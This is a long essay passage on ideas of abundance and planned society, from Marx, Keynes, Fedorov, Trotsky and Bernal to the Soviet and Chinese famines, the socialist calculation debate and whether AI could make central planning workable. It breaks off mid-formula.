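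Engels traced the idea to Saint-Simon, which worried the American socialist Hal Draper, who thought Saint-Simon's despotic schemes amounted to administering people "as if they were things". ABC-CLIO's *Administration of Things* describes Engels's version as a rational direction of society modelled on mass industry, but mass industry also involves giving people orders.

In his 1872 essay *On Authority*, Engels argued that a cotton mill's steam engine imposes fixed hours on everyone, whoever owns it, and that mastering nature subjects people to a "veritable despotism". If so, someone has to enforce the timetable. People will also disagree about whether to build a hospital or a railway, and technical knowledge cannot settle that.

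In 1873 the Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin predicted that workers who became rulers would stop being workers and would look down on the rest. Marx replied in his private notes that the manager of a workers' cooperative does not rule over its members in this way. The comparison holds while members can dismiss the manager and leave for another job, but it is much weaker when a single authority employs everyone and controls the newspapers, as the Soviet state later did. Ending private ownership removes one source of power over others, but officials can still gain power from information, weapons and control of jobs.

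### Whether plenty would end conflict

Some goods stay scarce however much a society produces. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch called them positional goods, because their value depends on how one person's share compares with another's. Even if everyone has a warm house, only one household can have the quietest house on the lake, and only one person can be head of the orchestra. Hegel's remark that people want to stand out from their neighbours implies the same limit. Marx said that wants grow with the power to satisfy them, so the amount needed for abundance rises as production does.

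A Marxist can reply that Marx's rule promises people what they need, and nobody needs to conduct the orchestra. Losing such a contest also matters less if the loser still has a home and a doctor. A society could make the lakeside a public park or assign the houses there by lottery. These are sensible answers, but they are still rules for sharing scarce things. People will argue over who gets those things, though abundance could make the arguments less desperate.

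The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who began as a defender of Marx's theory of history, made this complaint more general. In *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), he accused Marxists of relying on a "technological fix", expecting machines to produce so much that nobody would have to ask what people owe one another when goods are scarce. Cohen doubted that the planet could supply such plenty. He thought Marx counted on abundance because Marx was too pessimistic about how people would behave without it. In a later book, Cohen described friends on a camping trip who share their few pots and fishing rods fairly.

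The labour certificates partly defend Marx, because he designed them for a period when goods would still be scarce. But in the same text he dismissed talk of "fair distribution" as obsolete rubbish. Cohen was right that socialists need a case for equality that holds even if abundance never comes. It is less clear that the behaviour of friends on a weekend trip shows how millions of strangers would behave.

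### Whether nature sets a limit

Engels promised a "practically unlimited" increase in production, and said that people who controlled their own society would become the "real, conscious lord of nature". Taken literally, unlimited production needs an endless supply of soil, minerals and energy. Yet Marx opened the *Critique of the Gotha Programme* by rejecting the claim that labour is the source of all wealth, and wrote that nature is just as much a source. Engels also warned, in notes published after his death, that nature takes revenge for each human victory over it.

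The Japanese philosopher Kohei Saito has built a new reading of Marx on such remarks. In *Karl Marx's Ecosocialism* (2017), he studied the notebooks in which Marx copied passages from scientists. Marx read the chemist Justus von Liebig, who argued that sending food to the cities stripped farmland of nutrients that were never returned, and the botanist Carl Fraas, who argued that clearing forests had dried out whole regions. In *Marx in the Anthropocene* (2023), Saito argued that these studies led Marx to give up the belief that ever-growing production leads to communism, and that his final view was "degrowth communism". Saito takes the wealth that flows more abundantly in the higher phase of communism to be mostly wealth that people hold in common.

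There is good evidence that Marx read these authors, but less evidence that they changed his mind. Copying out a passage doesn't show that he agreed with it, and in 1875 he still expected the productive forces to increase. Whatever Marx believed, Saito's version of abundance is easier to reach than Engels's, because a society can have more free time and better libraries without using much more steel. It would still have to decide which goods to do without, and machines cannot make that decision for it.

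### Reading the fragment in the age of AI

Other readers of Marx still hope for material luxury. In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), the British writer Aaron Bastani argued that automation, solar power, gene editing and asteroid mining would push the cost of most goods towards zero, much as copying has done for recorded music. He thought firms could then profit only by keeping goods artificially scarce, for example with patents. He proposed starting with free public services, including housing and transport. But a song costs almost nothing to copy because the copy uses almost no material, while building a house takes a lot of it.

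Kuhar (2025), in *Veliki jezikovni modeli in obči intelekt*, a Slovene article on large language models, agrees that knowledge has become the driving force of production, as Marx predicted, but argues that so far this has led to new kinds of domination rather than Bastani's luxury. In her view, these models automate the general intellect, the knowledge people build up by working together, more than any individual's thinking. This fits how developers train them, using text that millions of people wrote. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) also finds the fragment an accurate description of AI. It recalls the Italian philosopher Antonio Negri's view that the general intellect is a living capacity of collective labour, whose value capital captures.

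In *Vectors for Workers*, Pasquinelli (2025) raises a problem for Marx's distinction between a machine and its use as capital. He argues that inventors usually design machines by copying how managers have divided up the work. For example, the French mathematician Gaspard de Prony split the calculation of logarithm tables among human calculators, and Charles Babbage then designed an engine to do the same steps. If machines are designed around the old organisation of work, changing their owner may leave much of it in place. Marx gave this worry some support when he wrote that employers had used inventions since 1830 as weapons against workers' revolts. Pasquinelli also notes that labour-saving machines do not always save labour. Ruth Schwartz Cowan and others found that household appliances left women with more work.

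technosphere.blog is more hopeful. Its author wants to abolish intellectual property, run AI as public infrastructure, perhaps on the model of Wikipedia, and pay everyone a basic income from the gains. PESA Agora's *Fragment on the Machines* similarly favours open-source systems and a public say in their design. The blog presents the fragment as a story of gradual change without class conflict or revolution. Marx's text doesn't quite support that, because he wrote that "the mass of workers must themselves appropriate their own surplus labour".

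Advanced AI makes that step harder. Marx's workers still watched over the machines, so they could stop production by walking out. If AI systems can also watch over the machines and do the research that improves AI, an owner can ignore a strike. e-flux's *The Automation of General Intelligence* looks for a firmer basis for politics in Marx's idea of the "general worker", the combined workforce whose cooperation keeps a factory running. But that basis weakens as factories need fewer people. Workers would then have to use votes and laws to win a share of what AI produces and a say in who owns it, and do so while governments still depend on them for taxes and soldiers.

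## Ending work, death and the limits of the body: visions from the 1870s to the 1930s

Marx and Engels wanted to change who owned the machines, and expected people to flourish as a result. Between the 1870s and the 1930s, other writers wanted larger changes. Some wanted to end most work but leave human beings much as they were. Others wanted science to abolish death or rebuild the body, so that people themselves would be different in the better society. Novelists objected throughout the period, and some of their objections have held up better than the plans.

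### Bellamy's industrial army

In *Looking Backward* (1888), a novel by the American journalist Edward Bellamy, a rich Bostonian falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in 2000. The nation has become the only employer. Everyone works from age twenty-one to forty-five, and everyone receives the same yearly credit, which they spend with a card.

In Bellamy's utopia, officials fill unpopular jobs, such as cleaning sewers, by shortening the hours until enough people volunteer. This copies the way a market fills jobs, but without paying anyone more. The state still forces people to work, and it keeps anyone who is fit but refuses in solitary confinement on bread and water until he agrees. Bellamy's characters say that living conditions have changed but human nature has not, so his aim was still a fair society for ordinary people.

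### Keynes's forecast

The British economist John Maynard Keynes thought capitalism would end most work without a revolution. He published *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) as the Great Depression began, and argued that the slump hid a much longer rise in wealth.

He calculated that if capital, such as houses, machines and railways, grew by 2 per cent a year, it would increase by about half in twenty years and about seven and a half times in a hundred (the exact figure is 7.2). He added that technical efficiency was rising by more than 1 per cent a year, and predicted that in a century the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as high.

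Keynes did not show how he combined the two rates, but his forecast needs only modest growth. Income per person must rise by 1.4 per cent a year to multiply by four in a century, and by 2.1 per cent to multiply by eight. Economists today often assume that a 1 per cent increase in capital raises output by about a third of 1 per cent. If the population stays level, Keynes's two rates then give growth of about 1.7 per cent a year, which makes people slightly more than five times as rich after a century.

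He then divided human needs into absolute and relative needs. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours have, and he thought humanity could soon meet them. They feel relative needs only because they want to be above their neighbours, and he admitted that these might be insatiable. He concluded that, without major wars or population growth, humanity could solve "the economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, within a hundred years.

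Keynes proposed a fifteen-hour week partly because he expected people to find idleness hard. He wanted to share the remaining work in three-hour shifts, which he thought would be "quite enough to satisfy the old Adam in most of us". He feared that the adjustment would cause a general nervous breakdown among people bred to strive.

### Why income rose and hours did not fall as far

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts checked the forecast against British records in *The 15-Hour Week* (2021). The first two forecasts in the table are Keynes's own, for 2030. The last two are Crafts's estimates of what Keynes would have predicted for a whole lifetime, assuming a fifteen-hour week, retirement at sixty-five and the life expectancy that experts of the 1930s foresaw.

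| | 1931 | Forecast | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK income per person (1931 = 1) | 1 | 4 to 8 | 5.15 |
| Men's paid hours a year | 2,500 | 780 | 1,840 |
| Hours of leisure and housework a man of 20 could expect in his life | 169,000 | 259,000 | 268,000 |
| Hours of leisure alone | 157,000 | 246,000 | 223,000 |

Keynes was right about income. By 2001 British income per person was almost 4.8 times its 1931 level, well within the range he predicted, even though Britain grew more slowly than most rich countries and his conditions were far from met. There was a world war, and the world's population has roughly quadrupled since he wrote. British income per person has grown by only about a tenth since 2011, but it is still well within the range.

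He was wrong about the working week. JILPT's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a Japanese compilation of official international figures, puts the average British worker at 1,512 hours in 2024, the American at 1,796 and the German at 1,331. These averages include part-time workers, and the compilers warn that they are better for tracking trends within a country than for comparing countries. But none of the seventeen countries listed comes near 780 hours. The American average has fallen only slightly since 1985, when it was 1,882.

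Economists offer several explanations. Higher pay lets people afford more time off, but it also makes them give up more money for each hour they don't work, and Keynes seems to have underestimated this second effect. New products and advertising created new wants. People also kept trying to match or outdo their neighbours, as Hegel had said they would, and Keynes had set these relative needs aside too quickly.

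Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* instead blames distribution, arguing that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s. This may explain why a shop assistant cannot afford a fifteen-hour week, but not why a lawyer who could afford one works longer. In the time diaries that Crafts used, highly educated British men did about 320 minutes of paid work a day in 1974, compared with 356 for poorly educated men. By 2014, the highly educated men did slightly more, 332 minutes compared with 318.

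Crafts's own explanation is that people took much of their leisure in retirement. In 1931 a man of twenty could expect fewer than five years of retirement, and by 2011 more than sixteen. Having to save for those years discourages men from cutting their hours while they are young. When retirement is included, men gained more time away from paid work than Keynes would probably have predicted, though they spent more of it on housework because many more of their wives had jobs.

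This supports part of the forecast, but the estimate covers only men. Crafts reports that in 1930 American women aged twenty-five to fifty-four did about forty-six hours of housework a week on top of ten hours of paid work. A fifteen-hour week in factories and offices would have done little to reduce their work.

### Fedorov and the duty to the dead

The Russian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903) thought every ordinary plan for progress was unjust because it did nothing for people who had already died. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov (1829—1903)*, he was a prince's illegitimate son who worked for twenty-five years as a librarian in Moscow. He proposed that all humanity should unite in the "common task" of using science to bring everyone who had ever died back to life.

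Fedorov argued from love that nobody can replace a person we love the way one citizen can replace another, and that remembering our dead parents is not the same as having them. If we really love them, he said, we must want them back. He was a devout Christian, but he thought it was false Christianity to accept death and wait for God to act. He believed death was caused by blind natural forces, like drought and disease, and that people could learn to control those forces.

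Kirill Chepurin and Alex Dubilet (2023), in *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons*, trace Fedorov's urgency to the great droughts and famines of the late nineteenth century. They also explain that he was hostile to progress, which he called "true hell", because he thought it let each generation live off the sufferings of the last and then look down on it. He considered socialism too narrow because it dealt with the inequality between rich and poor but ignored the larger one between the living and the dead.

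This complaint is serious because Hegel had called history a slaughter-bench, yet neither he nor Marx offered anything to its past victims. Fedorov thought the living owed them resurrection. He even believed that the living could not become immortal unless they also raised the dead.

Fedorov's practical plan was much weaker. As The Space Review explains, he expected expeditions to search the cosmos for particles that had once belonged to people's ancestors, and to settle the resurrected on other planets, since the Earth would be too small for them. But the same carbon atom may have belonged to many people, and any other carbon atom would do just as well. The resurrectors would instead need a record of how each person's atoms were arranged, above all in the brain, and decay destroys that record. Even with a perfect record, it is unclear whether they would bring a person back or make a copy.

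Fedorov hoped that a common task would end parties and struggle, and the scholar Sergei Prozorov treats him partly as a forerunner of Stalinism. Chepurin and Dubilet disagree, and Fedorov's writings give them some support, since he wrote that a society that needs surveillance and punishment has not grown up. But a duty that binds everyone, and that nobody can finish for centuries, leaves little room for anyone who would rather do something else.

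Russian cosmism was a loose movement of thinkers who wanted humanity to direct its own evolution, defeat death and settle space. The rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky met Fedorov at sixteen, though historians dispute how much Fedorov influenced his work on space flight. Alexander Bogdanov, a physician and revolutionary, hoped to rejuvenate people by exchanging blood between the old and the young, and died in 1928 after one such exchange. Both men shared Fedorov's ambition to master nature, but neither made raising the dead his main goal, and without that goal cosmism looks much more like the progress Fedorov condemned.

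### Trotsky's new human being

In *Literature and Revolution*, the Bolshevik leader Leon Trotsky (1924) set out a similar ambition for the Soviet state. In the closing pages he predicted that people would move mountains, redirect rivers and "lay down rules for the oceans". Forests and tigers would survive where people ordered them to remain. He had "not the slightest fear" that humanity would rebuild the earth in bad taste.

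He then predicted that people would bring breathing, digestion, circulation and reproduction under the control of reason and will, as Godwin had conjectured. They would use artificial selection and training to create "a higher social biologic type, or, if you please, a superman". The average person would equal Aristotle, Goethe or Marx, and some would be greater still.

Trotsky presented this as the last step in a sequence. People had used science to drive blind forces out of industry, revolution to drive them out of politics, and socialist planning to drive them out of the economy. Having stopped crawling before God, kings and capital, he argued, they would hardly submit to "the dark laws of heredity". This argument is persuasive only if the steps are alike. People who free themselves from a king stop someone else from ruling them, but artificial selection requires somebody to decide who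 will have children. Trotsky used the word "man" for both the people who would select and the people they would reject.

Trotsky expected conflict to continue. Parties would form over a giant canal, the weather or rival styles of music, but he thought that without classes nobody would cheat or take bribes. This is more plausible than a society without disagreement, though a farmer whose valley lay in the canal's path would have a material interest in the vote as well as an ideological one. The authorities suppressed the book after the Communist Party expelled him.

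### Bernal and the human zoo

The British physicist J. D. Bernal went further than Trotsky. He published *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* in 1929. According to Verso Books' *Red Scientist*, he wrote it before and while he was becoming a Marxist. The title refers to three obstacles to reason: the forces of nature, the human body, and our confused desires.

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, Bernal argued that a modern person lives mainly by thinking, so arms and legs have become "mere parasites" that use most of the body's food. He imagined that people would spend their first 60 to 120 years in ordinary bodies, with time for dancing, poetry and love. Surgeons would then move the brain into a short cylinder, supply it with fresh blood, and connect its nerves to cameras, microphones and mechanical limbs. The brain might live for three hundred or even a thousand years. Electrical links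 could join several brains into a compound mind, which would outlive its members by replacing each one as it died.

He anticipated the objection that people can operate clever machines without giving up their bodies. He replied that the body must eventually become the limit on what they can do, but gave no real evidence for this. He also conceded that surgeons would probably go ahead before anyone knew the effects on the mind, and that these might "wreck the whole organism".

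Bernal then asked whether everyone would change or only some. He thought altered bodies would be a lasting barrier between people, unlike the superficial differences of past aristocracies, which others soon copied. He suggested that scientists, technicians and people who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the population, might become a new species. The rest would be prosperous and content, and their rulers could use psychology to keep them in "perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom".

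Bernal saw two obstacles to a split. Science needs talented recruits and technicians from the whole population, and scientists feel loyal to other human beings. But he expected both to weaken as scientific institutions grew richer and more independent, especially in a future Soviet state. If the two groups had to share the Earth, the new species might reduce the numbers of the old one "in self-defense". If the new species left for space, it could keep the Earth as a "human zoo" whose inhabitants did not know anyone was watching them.

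It is hard to tell how much this troubled him. He gave his general scheme, or something like it, about an even chance, and wrote that the zoo "should please both sides". But he had found a problem with the kind of abundance for everyone that Bellamy and Keynes promised. They assumed that everyone would remain the same kind of creature, and once some people can remake themselves, the others may have no power to enforce such a promise.

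### The novelists' objections

Samuel Butler had already imagined machines displacing human beings in his satire *Erewhon* (1872). A traveller finds a country that has destroyed its machines, and reads the treatise that persuaded its people to do so. The treatise argues that consciousness once arose from matter that had none, so it could arise again in machines, which are changing far faster than animals ever did. Needing human help to reproduce does not set machines apart from living things, since red clover needs bees. Machines could also gain power over people without wanting it, because people profit from improving them and end up spending their lives fuelling and repairing them, unable to stop without starving.

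Another Erewhonian replies that machines are only extra limbs, as a spade lengthens the arm. This argument fits a spade, which its owner can put down, better than it fits factory machinery, because a factory owner must install the latest machine or go bankrupt, as Engels described. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who was generally hopeful about science, asked in *Daedalus* whether science might destroy the world, and called Butler's vision "even more horrible".

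E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909) describes a collapse that doesn't require conscious machines. People live alone in underground rooms, talk through screens, and press buttons for food, music and medical care. As the system improves, they lose the strength and skill to live without it, and eventually nobody understands it as a whole. When it begins to fail they get used to the faults, and when it stops they die. Forster's argument assumes both that people depend on the machine and that comfort removes their reasons for learning how things work. Dependence alone doesn't lead to this collapse, since city dwellers today rely on power grids that engineers understand and repair.

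The Russian novelist and engineer Yevgeny Zamyatin thought a government might keep everything working and still do terrible harm. In *We*, which he finished in 1921 and Soviet censors banned, people live in glass buildings and follow a single timetable. A poet explains that Adam and Eve had to choose between happiness and freedom, and that the state has corrected their mistake of choosing freedom. The state eventually treats dissent with an operation that removes the imagination. A rebel tells the narrator that there can be no last revolution, just as there is no last number.

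The other side's best advocate is Mustapha Mond, the World Controller in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932). Mond admits that his government has given up art, religion and free science, but argues that people are happier without them. He says he could easily cut the working day, but that when the government gave Ireland a four-hour day, people only became restless and took more drugs. When it filled Cyprus with highly intelligent people and left them to govern themselves, they fought a civil war over who would do the dull jobs.

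Mond's argument that happiness requires castes and conditioning is weak, because the experiments he cites are Huxley's inventions, and real countries have combined good health and long holidays with free elections. But if only contentment matters, it is hard to say what Mond's subjects have lost. Bernal wrote that the man of the future would probably discover that "happiness is not an end of life", but Bernal had offered only a contented life to the nine-tenths who stayed behind.

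## The Soviet and Chinese attempts to plan society and remake nature

In 1928, a year before Bernal published his book, the Soviet government adopted its First Five-Year Plan. Marx had refused to describe a future communist society in detail, so the Bolsheviks had little guidance for running an economy without private owners. Under Joseph Stalin, officials in Moscow set targets for factories and farms and paid for new industry with grain they took from the countryside. Mao Zedong's government in China later adopted much of this system. Both governments taught tens of millions of people to read, but they also caused famines that killed millions.

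### Collectivisation and the famine of 1932–33

The Soviet government needed grain to feed its growing cities and to trade abroad for machinery. From late 1929 it forced peasants to give up their family farms and join large collective ones, where officials could take the harvest more easily. Many peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over. By the summer of 1932, more than 60 per cent of rural households lived on collective farms.

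The famine that followed killed between 5 and 10.8 million people, according to estimates collected in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024). Between 2.6 and 3.9 million died in Ukraine, and 1 to 1.5 million in Kazakhstan.

Ukraine's grain harvest fell from 23.2 million tonnes in 1930 to 9.1 million in 1932, but this was still enough to live on. Markevich and colleagues calculate that people in rural Ukraine each needed about 0.78 kilograms of grain a day. The state took 4.2 million tonnes, which left them 0.5 kilograms. If it had taken nothing, they would have had one kilogram. The other Soviet republics grew enough to feed themselves without Ukraine's grain.

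Historians disagree about why so many Ukrainians died. Robert Conquest and Anne Applebaum described the famine as deliberate terror against Ukraine. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft blamed bad weather and a reckless policy that was not aimed at any nationality. Nobody has found an order from Stalin to starve Ukrainians. Markevich and colleagues compared provinces with similar harvests and found that the state took more grain from those with a larger share of ethnic Ukrainians, and that more people died there, even in provinces outside Ukraine. This is strong evidence of bias, though it does not prove that Stalin planned the famine from the start. In January 1933, when Stalin knew that people were starving, his government closed Ukraine's borders to stop peasants from leaving to find food.

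### Lysenko, the forest belts and the Aral Sea

The Soviet government also tried to remake plants and landscapes. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, promised to improve crops quickly. He rejected genetics and claimed that plants pass on changes they acquire from their surroundings, and that farmers could therefore train wheat to suit a cold climate. The police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison. In 1948 Lysenko announced that the party leadership had approved his views, and universities dismissed geneticists and stopped teaching genetics. Lysenko kept much of his influence until 1964.

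In October 1948 the Soviet government adopted a plan for the "transformation of nature", which called for planting more than five million hectares of trees across the dry southern steppe to protect fields from hot winds. The basic idea was sound, and the United States had planted similar belts in the 1930s. But Lysenko believed that plants of the same species do not compete. He had workers sow acorns in dense clusters, expecting the weak seedlings to sacrifice themselves for the strong. Huge numbers of trees died, and the government dropped the plan soon after Stalin's death in 1953.

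The damage to the Aral Sea lasted longer. From about 1960, Soviet planners diverted the two rivers that fed the sea, then the world's fourth-largest lake, to grow cotton in the Central Asian desert. By 2007 it had lost about nine-tenths of its area and most of its fish, and the wind was carrying salt and pesticides from the dry lake bed into nearby towns. Engineers had expected the lake to shrink, and some argued that the cotton would be worth more than the fish. The project did produce the cotton, but the people who lived by the lake had no say in the decision.

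### Literacy, industry and longer lives

Both governments also had achievements. About 28 per cent of people aged nine to forty-nine in the Russian Empire could read in 1897. In the Soviet Union, 57 per cent could by 1926 and 87 per cent by 1939. Soviet steel output rose from about 4 million tonnes in 1928 to 18 million in 1940, which helped the country survive the German invasion. Soviet life expectancy rose from about forty-four years in the mid-1920s to almost seventy in the mid-1960s. In China, life expectancy rose from around forty in 1950 to about sixty-five in 1980, despite the famine, and adult literacy rose from roughly a fifth to two-thirds.

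Japan, South Korea and Taiwan made similar gains without abolishing markets, so the gains did not require central planning. But China's life expectancy rose well above that of India, which was about as poor and had kept private farms and free elections. Communist governments seem to have been good at goals that were easy to define and similar everywhere, such as vaccinating every child or opening a school in every village. They did much worse when success depended on local conditions. Soviet men's life expectancy began to fall in the mid-1960s, when heart disease and alcohol had replaced infections as the main problems.

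### How the Great Leap Forward turned a target into a famine

China's Great Leap Forward began with a boast Mao made in November 1957. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had said that his country would overtake the United States in fifteen years, and Mao said that China would overtake Britain in the same time. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how he then made senior colleagues who had urged caution, including the premier Zhou Enlai, confess their mistakes in public. He promoted enthusiasts and removed some cautious provincial leaders. The government merged farms into enormous communes, and about 41 million people left farm work in a year, many of them to make iron and steel. *The Great Leap Forward* (Li and Yang, 2005) attributes this rush to a wishful belief that collective farming would greatly increase harvests.

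Local officials soon learned to report the harvests their superiors wanted. In June 1958 a commune in Henan reported a wheat harvest of fifteen tonnes a hectare. Others claimed more, and by September Guangdong was reporting about 450 tonnes of rice a hectare. Chinese rice farmers now average about seven. All twenty-two provinces for which Fan and colleagues have figures exaggerated their 1958 harvest. Jilin exaggerated least, adding 13 per cent, while Sichuan doubled its figure and Shandong quadrupled it.

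The leaders in Beijing knew that harvest reports were exaggerated but badly underestimated by how much. Even after allowing for false reports, the vice-premier for agriculture put the harvest at 425 million tonnes, or 375 million in the worst case. It was about 200 million. Mao began to worry about what to do with the supposed surplus, and the area sown with grain fell by about a tenth in 1959. That year's harvest was 15 per cent smaller than the previous one, yet the state collected at least a tenth more grain and exported a record 4.2 million tonnes.

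The government's quota system made the shortage much deadlier. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculate that after the state had taken its share in 1959, the countryside still had 2,329 calories per person a day, more than the 1,871 needed for heavy work and healthy children. People starved because the food was in the wrong places. Officials set each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and took nearly everything above what they thought people there needed. The simplified example below uses made-up numbers to show what happens when every region's harvest is 15 per cent smaller than expected.

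| | Fertile region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 200 | 100 |
| Grain the people need | 60 | 60 |
| Quota | 140 | 40 |
| Actual harvest | 170 | 85 |
| Grain left after the quota | 30 | 45 |

The two regions grow 255 units and need only 120, but people in both go hungry. Those in the fertile region suffer more because their quota is larger. In China too, death rates were higher in provinces that grew more food per person. Meng and colleagues estimate that inflexible quotas explain 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths.

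The Chinese government did not cut quotas in 1959, partly because officials were still reporting good harvests. It had done so after floods in 1954, when it lowered Hubei province's quota from 1.95 to 1.5 million tonnes. Yield targets from above added to the pressure on officials. In *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, Liu and Zhou (2017) compared counties whose locations gave them different targets. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the target led to 18 more deaths per 1,000 people in 1960.

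People who might have corrected the error had good reason to keep quiet. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap and its false reports at a meeting in Lushan in the summer of 1959, Mao purged him. In Xinyang, a district of Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960, while local leaders stopped refugees from leaving and hid the deaths. Mao was told of them only in October 1960. The head of the national statistics bureau had advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their local leaders and keep the real figures in case the central government asked for them.

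Fan and colleagues compared central and provincial decisions about grain to show that provincial officials knew more about the famine than the central government did. The central government decided how much grain to move out of each province, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to hungry peasants. By 1959 provincial officials were selling back more grain where the famine was worse, but the central government did not start to take less grain from the worst-hit provinces until 1961. By then it was also importing grain and sending workers back to the farms, and deaths fell quickly.

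Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 to 45 million, making the Great Leap Forward famine the deadliest in history. Some historians, including Frank Dikötter, think Mao knew far more than this account allows. Even if he did not, he was responsible for his ignorance, because he had punished people who told him the truth. The state had 16.5 million tonnes of grain stored in 1960, enough to save millions of lives.

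### Scott's four conditions

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the American political scientist James C. Scott identified four conditions that such disasters share, and China met all of them in 1958. First, the government simplifies society and nature so that it can measure and manage them, for example by replacing scattered family plots with one large farm. Second, its leaders hold what Scott called a high-modernist ideology, an excessive confidence that experts can use science to redesign society and master nature. Third, the government is authoritarian enough to impose the design by force. Fourth, civil society is too weak to resist.

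Scott thought such schemes fail because they ignore practical local knowledge, which he called *mētis*, a Greek word for cunning. A farmer may know which corner of a field floods in a wet spring without having written it down. During the Great Leap Forward, officials made farmers plant rice and wheat far too densely, following Lysenko's theory that plants of the same kind do not compete with each other. Many farmers knew this was a mistake but could not refuse.

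Scott's earliest example was milder. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, German foresters replaced mixed woods with neat rows of a single species, usually spruce. The first crop grew very well in the rich soil that the old forest had built up, but later crops often grew poorly because the foresters had removed the undergrowth, insects and fungi that kept the soil healthy.

Scott chose cases that failed, so his book cannot be used to estimate how often large schemes succeed. The campaign against smallpox also simplified, counted and tracked people across continents, and it worked. But this fits his theory quite well, because he blamed failure on the combination of all four conditions, and health workers usually had to adapt when they met resistance or made mistakes.

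### Could anyone calculate a good plan?

An honest government that listened to farmers would still have to decide how much of everything to produce. Economists had been arguing about whether socialists could do this rationally since 1920, when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises claimed they could not. Suppose a planner can build a bridge from steel or stone. In a market, prices show which material people value more for other purposes. If the state owns all the steel and stone, nobody trades them, so they have no market prices and the planner cannot tell which bridge wastes less. Counting hours of labour, as Marx proposed, does not help much because it ignores how scarce the materials are.

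The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board could set the prices itself. It would tell managers to produce at the lowest cost and keep expanding until another unit cost as much to make as its official price. The board would raise the price of steel when steel ran short and lower it when steel piled up. His scheme is a good answer to Mises in principle, since markets also find prices by trial and error, but it gives managers little reason to take risks or report their costs honestly.

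Friedrich Hayek thought that both sides had overlooked where the board would get its information. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) recounts his 1945 argument that the relevant facts never exist in one mind. A shipper knows about a half-empty lorry leaving tonight, and a shopkeeper knows what her customers will buy. Much of this knowledge changes daily or is hard to put into words. In Hayek's best-known example, a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin, although most of them never learn why the price rose.

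Soviet mathematicians approached the problem differently. In 1938 a plywood company asked Leonid Kantorovich how to divide its wood among its machines, and the next year he published what is now called linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when resources are limited. A small example shows how it works. A factory makes coats and boots, and has 100 hours of labour and 80 hours of machine time a day. A coat takes two hours of labour and one of machine time, and a pair of boots takes one hour of labour and two of machine time. The planner values a coat at 4 points and a pair of boots at 5. If *x* is the number of coats and *y* the number of pairs of boots, the problem is to make 4*x* + 5*y* as large as possible while

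2*x* + *y* ≤ 100 (labour) and *x* + 2*y* ≤ 80 (machine time).

In a problem like this, at least one of the best plans is always at a corner of the range of possible plans. Making only coats gives 50 coats, worth 200 points. Making only boots gives 40 pairs, also worth 200 points. The best plan is at the remaining useful corner, where making 40 coats and 20 pairs of boots uses up both resources and is worth 260 points.

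The calculation also produces prices. One more hour of labour would raise the best total by 1 point, to 261, and one more hour of machine time would raise it by 2, to 262. Economists call these gains shadow prices. From these, the planner can work out that another machine hour is worth twice as much as another labour hour, although nobody has bought or sold either, and so learn much of what Mises said a planner could never know.

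But the planner first had to know what people wanted, which the mathematics could not determine. If people came to want coats more, so that a coat was worth 12 points, the best plan would be to make no boots at all. The planner also needed honest figures. A manager hoping for an easier quota might claim to have only 60 machine hours, and the best plan would then be worth 220 points instead of 260.

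In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated how long it would take to solve this problem for a whole economy. The Soviet Union of 1983 had about 12 million different products. A good solver in 2012 could handle that many unknowns in a few minutes, but Shalizi generously assumed one second. A coat in Moscow doesn't help someone freezing in Smolensk, so the planner must count each product separately in each place. With 1,000 places, there are 12 billion unknowns. The time needed grows roughly as the number of unknowns to the power of 3.5, so a problem 1,000 times larger takes about 30 billion times as long, which is about a thousand years for one plan.

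Shalizi added that finding the right prices is just as hard as finding the right plan, which weakens Lange's case for having planners set prices. Real production also doesn't follow the linear rules in the example. An airline, for instance, spends almost as much to fly a half-empty plane as a full one, and planning problems with costs like these can be far harder to solve.

The estimate of a thousand years is probably too pessimistic now. It rests on a worst-case formula, but most products use only a few of the others as inputs, and good software can use this to shorten the calculation. Large data centres are also many millions of times faster than a desktop computer from 2012, though it is hard to divide this kind of problem among many chips. The quality of the data may be a harder problem than the arithmetic. *Optimizing things in the USSR*, an essay on Soviet planning, quotes a researcher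 who spent 90 per cent of his time cleaning up data.

### Whether AI changes the answer

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that transformative AI would weaken Hayek's case because it can record knowledge that used to stay in people's heads, by learning from sensors, sales and conversations, and because it can handle far more information than any human manager. They point out that head offices have been moving in this direction for decades. In the 1980s, a computer system at Mrs. Fields, an American chain of cookie shops, determined when each shop mixed dough and handed out free samples. Walmart linked all its shops to its headquarters by satellite, and managers there decided what each shop would stock.

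They illustrate the effect with a model of a head office and its local managers. The strength of coordination, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when the head office directs everything together. Local autonomy, α, is the share of that effort's ordinary value that a manager could produce alone. If there are *N* local units and the head office can process information about only *K* of them, central ownership is certain to produce more whenever

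λ > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1)).

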